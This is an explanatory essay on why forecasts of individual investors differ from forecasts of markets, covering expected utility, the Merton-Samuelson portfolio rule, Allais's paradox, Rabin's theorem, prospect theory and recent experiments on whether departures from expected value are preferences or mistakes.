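# Why predictions about individual investors differ from predictions about markets, and what psychological economics adds

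## The forecasts in question and the models behind them

Economists forecast the behaviour of single investors and of whole markets, and they usually derive both kinds of forecast from the same model of a person. In that model, an investor knows what she wants, weighs each possible outcome by its probability and takes the best option open to her. Psychological economics, or behavioural economics, changes the model to fit what researchers have found about how people actually judge and choose. Although a market is only people trading, a model that predicts one household's behaviour badly can still predict a market price well. For some questions, a model predicts the household's behaviour better than the price.

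### Three forecasts to judge

Take first a forecast about one household: it will hold half its savings in shares.

The second forecast, that shares will beat bonds by three percentage points a year over the next ten years, has a real counterpart. In the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecasts were a return of 7.0% a year over ten years for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and an average rate of 4.0% on ten-year US government bonds. Other forecasters expect a much smaller margin. *Setting realistic expectations* (2026), which the fund manager Vanguard published in October, gives 4.8% to 6.8% a year for American shares and 5.1% to 6.1% for American bonds, which leaves almost no margin.

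The third forecast is that the richest 1% will own 39% of the world's wealth by 2050. Alvaredo, Chancel and colleagues (2017), in *World Inequality Report 2018*, projected this rise from 33% in 2016, assuming "business as usual" and using China, Europe and the United States to represent the world. A newer projection from WID.world (2025), the database behind that report, has the top 1%'s share of income staying at 17% until 2050, which neither confirms nor contradicts the wealth forecast.

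The published forecasts come from different methods. The Philadelphia Fed polls forecasters, and Alvaredo and colleagues extend past trends. Vanguard runs a statistical model that assumes returns reflect what investors require for bearing risk, which is close to the standard picture. But a model of maximising investors can produce a forecast for all three questions, as the rest of this section explains.

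### Expected value, expected utility and risk aversion

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its money outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket that pays 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal chances, has an expected value of 10,000 ducats.

This has an old problem as a guide to conduct. In *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), first published in Latin in 1738, the Swiss mathematician Bernoulli imagined a very poor man who comes by exactly this ticket. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The same money is worth more to the poor man than to the rich one. Bernoulli proposed averaging the *utility* of the outcomes, meaning their worth to the person, instead of the money. That average is the expected utility.

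Bernoulli then suggested that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already has, which means that utility rises with the logarithm of wealth. Suppose a man with 100 ducats bets 50 on a fair coin toss. He ends with 50 or 150, and under logarithmic utility that prospect is worth the same to him as having √(50 × 150), or about 87 ducats, for certain. Taking the fair bet is therefore as bad for him as losing about 13 ducats. If he started with 200 ducats, the same bet would be as bad as losing only about 6.

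The best example in Bernoulli's paper is about insurance. A Petersburg merchant has goods at sea that will sell for 10,000 rubles if they arrive, and five in a hundred ships on that route are lost. His expected loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800, so going uninsured would leave him 300 rubles better off on average. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should still insure if his other wealth is below 5,043 rubles, and that anyone with more than 14,243 rubles does well to sell him the policy, so both can gain from the deal.

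This is risk aversion: preferring a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. Standard economics builds it in from the start, so a person who refuses a favourable gamble has not yet done anything irrational. (Prospect theory, which counts gains and losses from a reference point, parts company with the standard model elsewhere.)

The modern definition of rationality is looser than many people expect. In *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, Blume and Easley (2008) take a rational trader to be one who maximises expected utility given her own beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are correct. They point out that in the economies they study, rationality in this sense is compatible with almost any pattern of prices. The structure in prices comes from extra assumptions about what traders believe and how patient they are. So a forecast that "assumes rational investors" probably depends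 mostly on its other assumptions.

Economists usually measure risk aversion with a single number, γ. Someone with γ = 0 cares only about expected value, and γ = 1 gives Bernoulli's logarithmic utility. Someone with γ = 1 would pay about 0.5% of her wealth to avoid a coin toss that adds or removes 10% of it, and someone with γ = 3 would pay about 1.5%.

### How much to put in shares

In 1969 Robert Merton and Paul Samuelson each worked out how such a person should divide savings between a risky asset and a safe one. *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, a teaching note, derives the rule in a simplified setting. Let *s* be the fraction of savings in shares, φ the risk premium (the extra average return shares pay over the safe asset) and σ the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. Holding *s* in shares earns an extra *s*φ on average. The risk does harm worth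 γ*s*²σ²/2, which grows with the square of the holding. The difference between the two is largest where

$$s = \frac{\varphi}{\gamma\,\sigma^2}$$

With a premium of 5%, volatility of 18% and γ = 3, the formula gives 0.05 / (3 × 0.0324), or about 51%. This is the first forecast, that the household holds about half its savings in shares.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. At γ = 2 it is 77%, and at γ = 5 it is 31%. Cutting the premium to 3% with γ = 3 also gives 31%. Nobody can look up a household's γ, so a confident answer of 51% should raise some suspicion. The formula has no finite answer at γ = 0, which nobody seriously proposes as a description of people. Risk then does no harm, so every extra dollar in shares looks like a gain, and a pure expected-value maximiser would borrow without limit to buy more.

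The rule also assumes a person with no wages or pension. According to the teaching note, someone with other income that doesn't move in step with the stock market should take more risk with their savings. By the model's own logic, then, 51% is too low for most working households, and a forecast that ignores their other income will be wrong even if psychology plays no part.

### Average returns and typical growth

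"Average return" can mean the average simple return or the average log return, and the difference between them can be as large as the margin in the second forecast. A simple return is the percentage gain in a period. A log return is the logarithm of one plus that gain, and its average determines how fast wealth grows in the long run.

Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, use a coin toss to distinguish the average return from the growth of one player's wealth over time. Heads adds 50% to the player's wealth, tails takes away 40%, and the player bets everything on each toss. The average simple return is +5% a round. But a head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 over two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. The average log return is therefore negative, (0.405 − 0.511) / 2 = −0.053 a round.

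Both numbers are correct. *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria* (2025) distinguishes between someone who plays a great many copies of the game side by side, and earns close to the 5%, and someone who keeps reinvesting a single stake, and is subject to compounding. After 100 rounds, the expected value of a $100 stake is about $13,150, but the median player has 52 cents and only about 14% of players are ahead. *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) attributes the rising average to a few players who become extremely rich while almost everyone else ends with next to nothing. Only about one player in 62,000 tosses at least 71 heads in the 100 rounds, but these players account for more than half of the expected total.

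One can accept Peters and Gell-Mann's arithmetic without accepting their conclusion that economists should drop utility and define rational choice as making wealth grow as fast as possible over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) gives the condition under which a growth maximiser and an expected-utility maximiser behave identically, and for wealth that compounds like this the matching utility is Bernoulli's logarithm. A person with that utility would refuse to stake everything on the coin but would stake a quarter of her wealth each round, making her wealth grow at about 0.6% a round. The portfolio rule gives very nearly the same stake. Someone with γ = 3 would stake less and accept slower growth. Samuelson argued in 1979 that a long horizon gives such a person no reason to change her mind, which seems right if γ describes what she wants.

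The average log return on shares is roughly the average simple return minus half the variance. At 18% volatility the gap is 1.6 percentage points a year, so a simple average of 7% compounds at about 5.4%, which is within Vanguard's range for shares. Vanguard specifies that its figures are geometric, meaning compound growth, whereas the Philadelphia Fed says only that its figure is an "annual-average" return. If the Fed's panel meant simple returns, the two forecasts are nearly the same for shares and differ mainly on bonds.

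The distinction also matters for the household, because the portfolio rule uses a simple premium. If we take the midpoints of Vanguard's ranges and treat bonds as safe, the rule puts 2% of savings in shares when we use the 0.2-point margin as it stands, and 19% when we first convert it to a simple premium.

### From one household to ten thousand

Suppose the model's 51% is right on average, but households' holdings vary around it with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, for reasons outside the model such as an inheritance, a nervous spouse, or a forgotten account. Then 51% is nearly useless as a forecast for one household.

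If each household's deviation is an independent error, the standard deviation of the average over 10,000 households is 30 / √10,000, or 0.3 points. The average will then lie between 50.4% and 51.6% nineteen times in twenty, even though the forecaster knows no more about any one household than before.

If a frightening year leads every household to hold 5 points less than the model predicts, the average will also be 5 points below the prediction, whether there are ten thousand households or ten million. An error that many people share at once, like this one, is called a common error.

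Averaging also works well here because a holding lies between 0% and 100%. Wealth has no upper limit, so a few very large fortunes can dominate an average. In the coin game, the one player in 62,000 who wins the most supplies the bulk of the expected total. Most groups of 10,000 players would include no such winner, so the group's average would usually fall far short of $13,150. For the same reason, a large population does less to make forecasts of wealth concentration reliable.

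### How a price forms, and what an efficient market is

A share price settles where the total number of shares that investors want to hold equals the number that exist. Each investor influences the price in proportion to the money they have to invest, so a fund with a billion dollars has as much influence as ten thousand households with $100,000 each.

Suppose all investors follow the portfolio rule with γ = 3 and 18% volatility, and shares make up 60% of all wealth. At a premium of 5%, investors want to hold only 51% of their wealth in shares, so they try to sell and the price drops. Future payments stay the same, so the lower price raises the expected return, and the selling stops once investors are willing to hold all the shares. The premium has to be 3 × 0.0324 × 0.6, or 5.8%, for them to hold 60% (slightly less in practice, since the fall in price also shrinks the 60%). This calculation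 produces a number for the second forecast from a model of maximising investors.

A share's fundamental value is what its future payments are worth today. Econlib's *Efficient Capital Markets* describes the usual argument that prices stay near this value because investors look for mispriced shares and their trades push the price back. Fama (1970) called a market efficient when its prices "fully reflect" the available information. Cochrane and Moskowitz, in *Efficient Markets and Empirical Finance*, attribute this to competition. If news shows that a $100 share will be worth $110 tomorrow, traders buy today and keep bidding until the share is no longer underpriced.

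An efficient market can still fall by half when bad news arrives, and the definition of efficiency doesn't require every investor to be sensible. Fama noted that this definition is too general to test without a model of how prices form. A researcher who finds a strange pattern in returns may therefore have found an inefficiency or may have used the wrong model.

### Why a market might do better than its members

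This could happen in three ways. First, investors' errors may be independent and largely cancel in total demand, so no single investor has to be right. Second, some investors may know better and trade against the rest, buying underpriced assets and selling overpriced ones. This is arbitrage, and it requires informed investors who already have enough money. Blume and Easley quote Fama's 1965 suggestion that enough sophisticated traders might prevent bubbles from forming. The third way is slower. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast better than average would accumulate wealth, which would give their forecasts increasing weight in the price. Blume and Easley call this the market selection hypothesis.

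A famous defence of unrealistic models underlies all of this. Critics had long complained that economics rests on outmoded psychology. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, answered that a theory should be judged by whether its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. An observer could predict an expert billiard player's shots very well by supposing that he plays *as if* he solved equations before each one, even though he doesn't. In the same way, Friedman argued, economists may treat firms as if they maximised their returns, partly because those that don't tend to disappear.

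Friedman's defence is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, but it covers less than its users often want. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that if selection is the real reason for believing in maximisation, economists should put selection into the model and see what follows. Friedman's own examples also show the defence's limits. The textbook law of falling bodies works for a ball dropped from a roof but not for a feather, and Friedman counted knowing where a formula works as part of the theory. A model's success in predicting share prices is therefore a reason to trust it only for share prices. The billiard player is also an expert, selected by years of winning and losing, whereas most households choose a pension fund only a handful of times in their lives. The defence gives almost no support to the first forecast, because there the model has to predict the investor's choice itself.

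## Predicting how one person chooses between risky options

The forecast that a household will hold half its savings in shares relies on expected utility to describe how one person chooses. Economists and psychologists have tested that description since the 1950s, mostly by offering people simple gambles and recording which they take. Any replacement has to fit two results in particular, Allais's paradox and Rabin's theorem. Prospect theory fits both, but it has more parameters than expected utility, and estimates that fit one set of choices can fail to predict the next set.

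### Allais's paradox

In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published a counter-example to expected utility theory that used extremely large prizes. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Kahneman and Tversky gave 72 people a version with moderate prizes. The prizes were hypothetical amounts in Israeli pounds, at a time when the median family took home about 3,000 pounds a month.

| Problem | Option | Payoffs | Chosen by |
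|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | 18% |
| 1 | B | 2,400 for certain | 82% |
| 2 | C | 33% chance of 2,500, otherwise nothing | 83% |
| 2 | D | 34% chance of 2,400, otherwise nothing | 17% |

Most of them (61%) chose both B and C, and no utility function allows that combination. Let *u* be the utility of each prize and set *u*(0) = 0, which is harmless because utility has no natural zero. Choosing B over A means

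$$u(2400) > 0.33\,u(2500) + 0.66\,u(2400)$$

and taking 0.66 *u*(2400) from both sides leaves 0.34 *u*(2400) > 0.33 *u*(2500). But choosing C over D means 0.33 *u*(2500) > 0.34 *u*(2400), which is the exact opposite. The algebra assumes nothing about the shape of *u*, so making the person more or less risk averse doesn't help.

The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Under expected utility, a chance that both options share can't affect the choice between them. It evidently does affect most people's choices, because removing it turns B from a sure thing into a gamble.

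Professionals do this too. Tversky and Kahneman (*Advances in Prospect Theory*, 1992) gave 156 money managers a similar pair of problems, with payoffs that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a gamble that could pay $75,000. In the second, which removed a $25,000 payoff that both options shared, 77% preferred the gamble. Just over half of the managers made both choices.

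The same taste for certainty appears in insurance. Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine that they were undecided about insuring some property at the going premium. The company then offers a policy at half the premium. If there is damage, there is an even chance that the customer pays the other half and is fully covered, or gets her money back and bears the whole loss. Someone with curved utility should accept, because the policy removes half the risk and paying half the premium hurts her less than half as much as paying all of it. But 80% refused. The popularity of insurance is therefore weaker evidence for curved utility than it looks, though curved utility may well be why Bernoulli's merchant insured his cargo.

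### Why curved utility can't explain the refusal of small bets

Suppose someone refuses a 50:50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110. The standard explanation is that each extra dollar is worth less to her the richer she is, so gaining $110 matters less to her than losing $100. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin, 2000) shows that this explanation has absurd consequences. Rabin's calibration theorem covers every utility function in which more money is better and each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before. A person with such a function who refuses a modest favourable bet at every level of wealth must also refuse much larger bets that almost anyone would take. If she refuses the $100/$110 bet at every level of wealth, for example, she must also refuse a 50:50 bet to lose $1,000 or gain any amount, however large.

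To see why, divide her money into slices of $110. Refusing the bet means that the next $110 is worth no more to her than the last $100 she already has. That $100 is the least valuable part of her last $110, so it is worth at most 10/11 of it. Each slice is therefore worth at most 10/11 of the slice below. Call the first slice she could win one unit. All the money she could ever win is then worth at most

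$$1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots = 11 \text{ units}$$

In the other direction, the slices she already owns are worth at least 1.1 units, 1.21 units, and so on. The top nine, totaling $990, are together worth at least 14.9 units. Losing $1,000 would therefore hurt her more than winning a billion dollars would help her.

Someone with $100,000 would need a risk aversion γ of about 90, far above the normal range, to refuse the bet to lose $100 or gain $110. The portfolio rule, which gave 51% in shares at γ = 3, gives less than 2% at γ = 90. An analyst who measured a client's risk aversion with small bets and used the result in the rule would predict that the client would hold almost no shares.

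The problem largely remains even if a person refuses the bet only at some levels of wealth. Rabin calculated that if a person refuses a 50:50 bet to lose $100 or gain $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 she must also refuse a 50:50 bet to lose $4,000 or gain $635,670.

Another reply, from Cox and Sadiraj, is summarised by Schechter (2006) in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*: the problem affects expected utility defined over wealth but not expected utility defined over income. This is correct, but accepting it means conceding the main point, because a person who values the $110 and the $100 as separate amounts, whatever she already owns, is judging gains and losses from a reference point. Repairs that keep final wealth as the thing people value are less promising, because Safra and Segal (2008) proved in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility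 Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility.

Commenters on *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a forum post about the theorem, raised the more practical objection that anyone offered a favourable bet may suspect a trick or may not think five dollars worth the trouble. These reasons surely explain some refusals on the street. They are less convincing for an experiment in *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017), where dice decided the outcomes and a volunteer publicly drew the choices that would be paid. Of the 77 students, 88% refused a 50:50 bet to lose €10 or gain €11.

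Bleichrodt and colleagues then directly tested the effect of the reference point. In one version, students would receive an extra €11 and chose between keeping it and a roughly even bet to lose €10 or gain €11. In the other, they would receive an extra €1 and chose between a sure €10 and a roughly even chance of €21. In both versions, the cautious choice leaves a student €11 better off, and the bet leaves her €1 or €22 better off. Yet 78% were cautious when the bet involved a loss, and 62% when it didn't. The difference is real but moderate for such a small group, and some students probably added the extra payment to the amounts in the choice. The experiment is good evidence that the reference point matters, but weaker evidence for the paper's larger claim that nothing else contributes to Rabin's paradox.

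### Prospect theory in full

In prospect theory, a person chooses in two stages. She first frames the options, which includes settling on a reference point, usually what she has now. She then values each option by its gains and losses from that point. Tversky and Kahneman admit that no formal theory of framing exists, so the forecaster has to supply the reference point.

The value function turns a gain or loss of *x* dollars into what it is worth to the person. With the 1992 estimates, it is

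$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

The exponent of 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter slightly less than the one before, for both gains and losses. The loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 makes a loss count for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

The weighting function turns a probability *p* into the weight it carries in the decision:

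$$w(p) = \frac{p^{c}}{\left(p^{c} + (1-p)^{c}\right)^{1/c}}$$

Here *c* is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For gains, a 5% chance gets a weight of 0.13, a 50% chance gets 0.42 and a 95% chance gets 0.79. People with this function overweight small probabilities and underweight moderate and large ones.

If a gamble has several possible gains, the weight of each one is *w* of the chance of doing at least that well, minus *w* of the chance of doing strictly better. Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, you roll a die and receive that many dollars if the number is even, or pay that many if it is odd. Winning $6, $4 and $2 each have a one in six chance, but their weights are 0.24, 0.10 and 0.08. The best and worst outcomes therefore get extra weight because they are extreme, as well as because they are unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky's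 1979 version weighted each probability separately, which could give a gamble a higher value than one that was plainly better.

The weighting function also resolves Allais's paradox. With the 1992 estimates, raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, whereas raising it from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005. That is why a person can choose B in the first problem and C in the second. The 0.088 is approximate because Tversky and Kahneman recommend the formula for probabilities between 5% and 95%.

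Now take a 50:50 bet to win $150 or lose $100. Its expected value is +$25, and for someone with $100,000 and γ = 3, expected utility puts it at about $24.77. In prospect theory, the value of winning $150 is 82.2 and the value of losing $100 is −129.5. The weights are 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss, so the prospect value is

$$0.421 \times 82.2 - 0.454 \times 129.5 \approx -24$$

She refuses the bet because, to her, it is as bad as losing about $15 for certain. This is mostly due to loss aversion. If she weighed losses the same as gains, the prospect value would be about +8 and she would accept.

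### The fourfold pattern

Expected utility theory with a curved utility function predicts that people will be cautious about every fair gamble. Tversky and Kahneman found that people were cautious in two kinds of situation and sought risk in two others. For each gamble, the table shows the sure amount that the median person in their experiment considered equally good, next to the amount given by the fitted formulas.

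| Gamble | Expected value | Median sure equivalent | From the formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

The median person prefers an unlikely gain to its expected value in cash, as people do when they buy lottery tickets. When a gain is likely, she accepts a sure payment $17 below its expected value. She pays more than the expected loss to avoid an unlikely loss, as people do when they buy insurance. When a loss is likely, she gambles on escaping it rather than pay the expected loss of $95 to settle.

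In prospect theory, this pattern comes from the curve of the value function and the way people weight probabilities. The curve makes people cautious with gains and willing to gamble with losses, at any probability. People underweight high probabilities, which strengthens both tendencies. They overweight low probabilities, which usually reverses both tendencies because the value function is nearly straight.

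### Where the estimates come from

The famous estimates come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each attended three one-hour sessions for a flat $25. On each trial, a computer displayed a gamble and seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second set of seven, more closely spaced, narrowed the range in which the student switched, and Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint of that range as the gamble's sure equivalent. They did this for 56 gambles and added eight problems, six of which mixed gains with losses. They then fitted the formulas to each student separately and published the medians of the individual estimates.

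The published medians don't reproduce all of the students' own answers. Under those medians, the smallest gain that makes a 50:50 risk of losing $100 acceptable is about $274, but the median student in the experiment wanted $202. A gain of $150 is too small by either figure, but a forecaster using the medians would wrongly predict that the median student would refuse a gain of $230.

Individual answers also varied a lot around the medians. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the whole fourfold pattern. One of the other three did nearly the opposite for unlikely outcomes, taking the risk in only 16% of choices about gains and in 80% of choices about losses. When students priced the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of prices averaged only 0.55, so even a perfect model of each student would have missed many individual answers.

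Tversky and Kahneman found no general trait of risk aversion. Students who were more cautious about likely gains tended, if anything, to gamble slightly more on likely losses. This is a problem for risk questionnaires, because a client's behavior with one kind of risk is a poor guide to her behavior with another. The typical figure for loss aversion has held up better. Bleichrodt and colleagues measured it at about 2 among students in Rotterdam 25 years after Tversky and Kahneman's study.

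### Predicting new choices

In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing only the currencies and amounts to suit the place and time. The results replicated for 94% of the items and for 12 of the 13 comparisons that Kahneman and Tversky had drawn from them, although some effects were smaller. A forecaster can rely on these findings to predict which option most people will choose in similar problems.

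Predicting a new choice from old estimates is harder. A simple test uses the problems Kahneman and Tversky reported in 1979, four pairs of gambles with gains and the same four with losses. With the 1992 estimates, the formulas pick the majority's choice in six of the eight. The two misses are a 90% chance of 3,000 against a 45% chance of 6,000, and its mirror image in losses. In these two problems, 86% of people preferred the likelier gain and 92% the less likely loss. The formulas give the two options in each pair nearly equal values, and lowering the exponent from 0.88 to 0.84 makes all eight predictions correct. Prospect theory can therefore easily fit these choices, but predictions from the published estimates would have been wrong in two cases where most people agreed.

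The most damaging test of prospect theory uses a series of choices that Harry Markowitz devised in 1952. In *Anomalies to Markowitz's Hypothesis and a Prospect-Theoretical Interpretation*, Scholten and Read asked 255 people to choose between a sure amount and an even chance of double or nothing. The sure amount rose from $0.25 to $250,000, first as a gain and then as a loss, or the other way round. Prospect theory clearly predicts that people will take every sure gain and gamble on every loss, because at even chances its value function and its weighting function both favor those choices.

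Only 1% of them did so, as did 2% of the 569 people in a later experiment. These figures are weaker evidence against the theory than they seem, because the pattern requires fourteen choices in a row without a slip, and someone who followed the theory three times out of four would complete it only about 2% of the time. Random slips don't explain the totals, however, because the majority changed sides as the stakes rose. Most people gambled when the gain was small and took the sure thing when it was large, and the majority's choices over losses shifted in the same direction. The choices were hypothetical, which is almost unavoidable when one of them involves losing $250,000.

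Scholten and Read kept prospect theory but let people differ in how their value functions curve and how heavily they weight probabilities. This version accounted for the choices of 51% of people in the even-chance series, against 2% for a more standard one. Some of that gain arises because the adapted version allows more patterns of choice, so a prediction they tested on the 569 people is better evidence. Some people avoid the risk when a possible loss is small and gamble when it is large. The adapted theory implied that some people who did this at one-in-ten odds would gamble on both small and large losses at even odds, and that few would change in the opposite direction. Of the people who switched between these two patterns, 86% switched in the predicted direction.

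Seror (2026), in *How Many Mechanisms?*, measures how far a few simple rules can account for all of a person's decisions. The analysis starts from eight rules, such as choosing the option with the better worst case or the one with the better most likely payoff. Two of the eight are "take the left option" and "take the right option", which guarantees that some rule fits every choice. In the largest dataset, 686 people made about 517 decisions each. Among people whose data had not been used to select the rules, two rules captured 71% of the structure beyond what the left and right rules provide automatically. One was to go by the most striking difference between the payoffs, and the other was to compare the most likely payoffs. Four rules captured 90%.

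Seror also fitted prospect theory to each person and simulated the choices it would generate. For 61.5% of people, the real choices followed a few rules more closely than the simulated ones did. With BEAST, the leading predictive model for this type of problem, the share was still 52.9%. These percentages call for caution because the rule-like structure in the choices is small (0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1), the fitted version of prospect theory had no loss aversion, and the 61.5% falls to 23% when the calculation accounts for which problems each person faced. In a dataset of 139 people, the share was only 1.4% for a model that gave each person her own reference point. So prospect theory probably doesn't fully explain how people choose, but Seror's results don't establish that a few simple rules would forecast better.

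### Choosing a model for a forecast

Expected utility predicts a person's choices well enough when the stakes are large compared with their wealth, the probabilities are moderate and no outcome is framed as a loss. Rabin, a critic of the theory, thinks it adequately explains why people insure against large losses. It also does well when someone judges many bets together. A person who refuses one 50:50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200 would almost certainly accept a hundred of them as a package, because the expected gain is $5,000 and the chance of losing money overall is 1 in 2,300.

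For small stakes that people judge together, expected value is simpler than expected utility and gives nearly the same answer. Rabin argues that because an expected-utility maximiser should be almost indifferent to risk at laboratory stakes, experiments in which expected utility predicts better than expected value are evidence *against* expected utility.

Prospect theory's extra parameters are justified when a choice mixes gains with losses, includes a sure thing, or depends on a small probability, and when the forecaster has good evidence of the reference point. Researchers dispute whether the theory describes what people really want or their difficulty with complicated gambles, but a forecaster can often use it without settling that question.

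Prospect theory needs care when applied to the household's savings. With the same 5% premium and 18% volatility, we can treat a year's extra return on shares as an even chance of +23% or −13%. If the household takes the safe return as its reference point, the 1992 estimates give shares a negative prospect value, so it holds none. A smaller holding would still have a negative value, because halving it shrinks the gain and the loss by the same factor. If the premium is high enough to make the prospect value positive, the model predicts that the household will borrow as much as it can to buy shares. Zero is a much stronger prediction than the 51% from expected utility, and it depends on the assumption that the household judges its gains and losses once a year, which is part of an idea called myopic loss aversion.

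Prospect theory has five parameters (two exponents, a loss-aversion coefficient and two weighting parameters), so it can fit a few dozen noisy answers from an investor quite closely without capturing anything stable about her. The easiest check is to fit the model to some of her choices and see whether it predicts the rest better than expected value and expected utility do. Estimates are also suspect if they change a lot when a few questions are dropped, as is a forecast that reverses when an exponent changes from 0.88 to 0.84. The reference point deserves the most suspicion because an analyst can adjust it without appearing to adjust a parameter. If the analyst sets it at a client's current wealth to explain why she refused one investment, and at the wealth she hoped for to explain why she accepted a similar one, the model fits both decisions but couldn't have predicted either.

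## Deciding whether the departures are preferences or mistakes

A model that predicts people's choices in an experiment may fail once they have more experience, more money at stake or an adviser. Suppose a saver holds no shares because losses hurt her more than gains please her. That is a preference, and a forecaster can expect her to keep it after someone explains the arithmetic. If she holds none because she finds shares hard to value and settles for a rough guess, she may be making a mistake. A simpler task, or stakes large enough to justify more thought, could change her choice.

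Training doesn't always correct mistakes, however. In *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, Quispe-Torreblanca and Birnbaum found that people kept choosing gambles plainly worse than the alternative after training.

### Gambles with the risk removed

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, tried to separate the two explanations by removing the risk from gambles while keeping their descriptions. Participants saw sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 contained nothing. In the lottery version, the computer would open one box at random and pay what was inside. In the "mirror" version, it would open all 100, add up the money and pay the total divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at any other amount is making a mistake, whatever their attitude to risk.

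Participants valued twelve lotteries and a mirror of each using a price list, much as in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 experiment. Each row offered a choice between the boxes and a sure amount, which changed by $1 from row to row. Ten of the lotteries involved winning or losing $25, with chances from 10% to 90%. The other two measured loss aversion by combining a possible gain with a possible loss.

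The main sample was 184 people recruited online, and another 489 took part in variants and an earlier run. Each person valued all the lotteries and all the mirrors, with the two sets presented in random order. One in five participants received a payment based on one of their choices.

People valued lotteries and mirrors almost alike. The fourfold pattern of caution and risk-seeking was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who departed further from expected value in the lotteries also tended to do so in the mirrors (correlation 0.62). Only 14% of people showed the pattern in the lotteries but not in the mirrors, which is what we would expect if it came purely from attitudes to risk.

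Oprea concluded that much of the pattern comes from complexity, meaning the effort of working out what something is worth. The arithmetic doesn't seem to be the obstacle, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. In a version with university students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was smaller in both lotteries and mirrors, as one would expect if it were a mistake. But this version changed the people, their training and the stakes together, so we can't tell which mattered.

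### Did people understand the mirrors?

Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed Oprea's data in 2025 and concluded that many participants had been confused. Simonsohn summarised the main results on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Before the valuations, participants answered four comprehension questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, each with three possible answers. Seventy-five percent got at least one wrong. Among the remaining 25%, the median person valued the mirrors at their expected value and the lotteries much as prospect theory predicts. The close match between lottery and mirror valuations in the full sample therefore came from the people who had made errors.

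In Oprea's experiments, 21% of participants also gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, 12.4% gave such answers, a higher share than in any of the earlier studies in the comparison.

Careless answers matter because on a price list they can imitate probability weighting. Suppose the list runs from $0 to $25. Someone who picks a row at random will give an average answer of $12.50 for every gamble, which is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 and far too low for a 90% chance. Now suppose that four people in five value every gamble at exactly its expected value and the fifth answers at random:

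| Gamble | Expected value | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance to win $25 | $2.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 90% chance to win $25 | $22.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |
| 10% chance to lose $25 | −$2.50 | −$4.50 | −$2.50 |
| 90% chance to lose $25 | −$22.50 | −$20.50 | −$22.50 |

The means show the whole fourfold pattern, although nobody in this group weights probabilities at all.

Noise may therefore have exaggerated the probability weighting in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates too, but it can't explain Allais's paradox. When people choose between two options, random answers pull the share choosing each one towards 50%. In each problem, more than 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants chose the same option.

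### Oprea's reply

Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the result still holds for the mean valuations of the error-free 25%. In all ten tasks that measure the fourfold pattern or loss aversion, their mean valuations of the mirrors departed from expected value in the direction prospect theory predicts. Oprea called the median a "knife's edge" statistic for these data, because a slightly different spread of answers would have moved it away from expected value. About three quarters of all departures from expected value were in the direction prospect theory predicts, for both lotteries and mirrors.

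Oprea also defended the comprehension questions as training. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from start to finish. Only 10% of participants consistently answered as if a mirror were a lottery.

Oprea is probably right that one early slip is a poor reason to discard someone's data. The appeal to the mean is less convincing, because random answers distort the mean. A person picking rows at random will overvalue a 10% chance of $25 about nine times in ten, so we should expect most departures to go the same way. The correlation between lotteries and mirrors has a similar weakness, since someone careless with one set of boxes is likely to be careless with the other.

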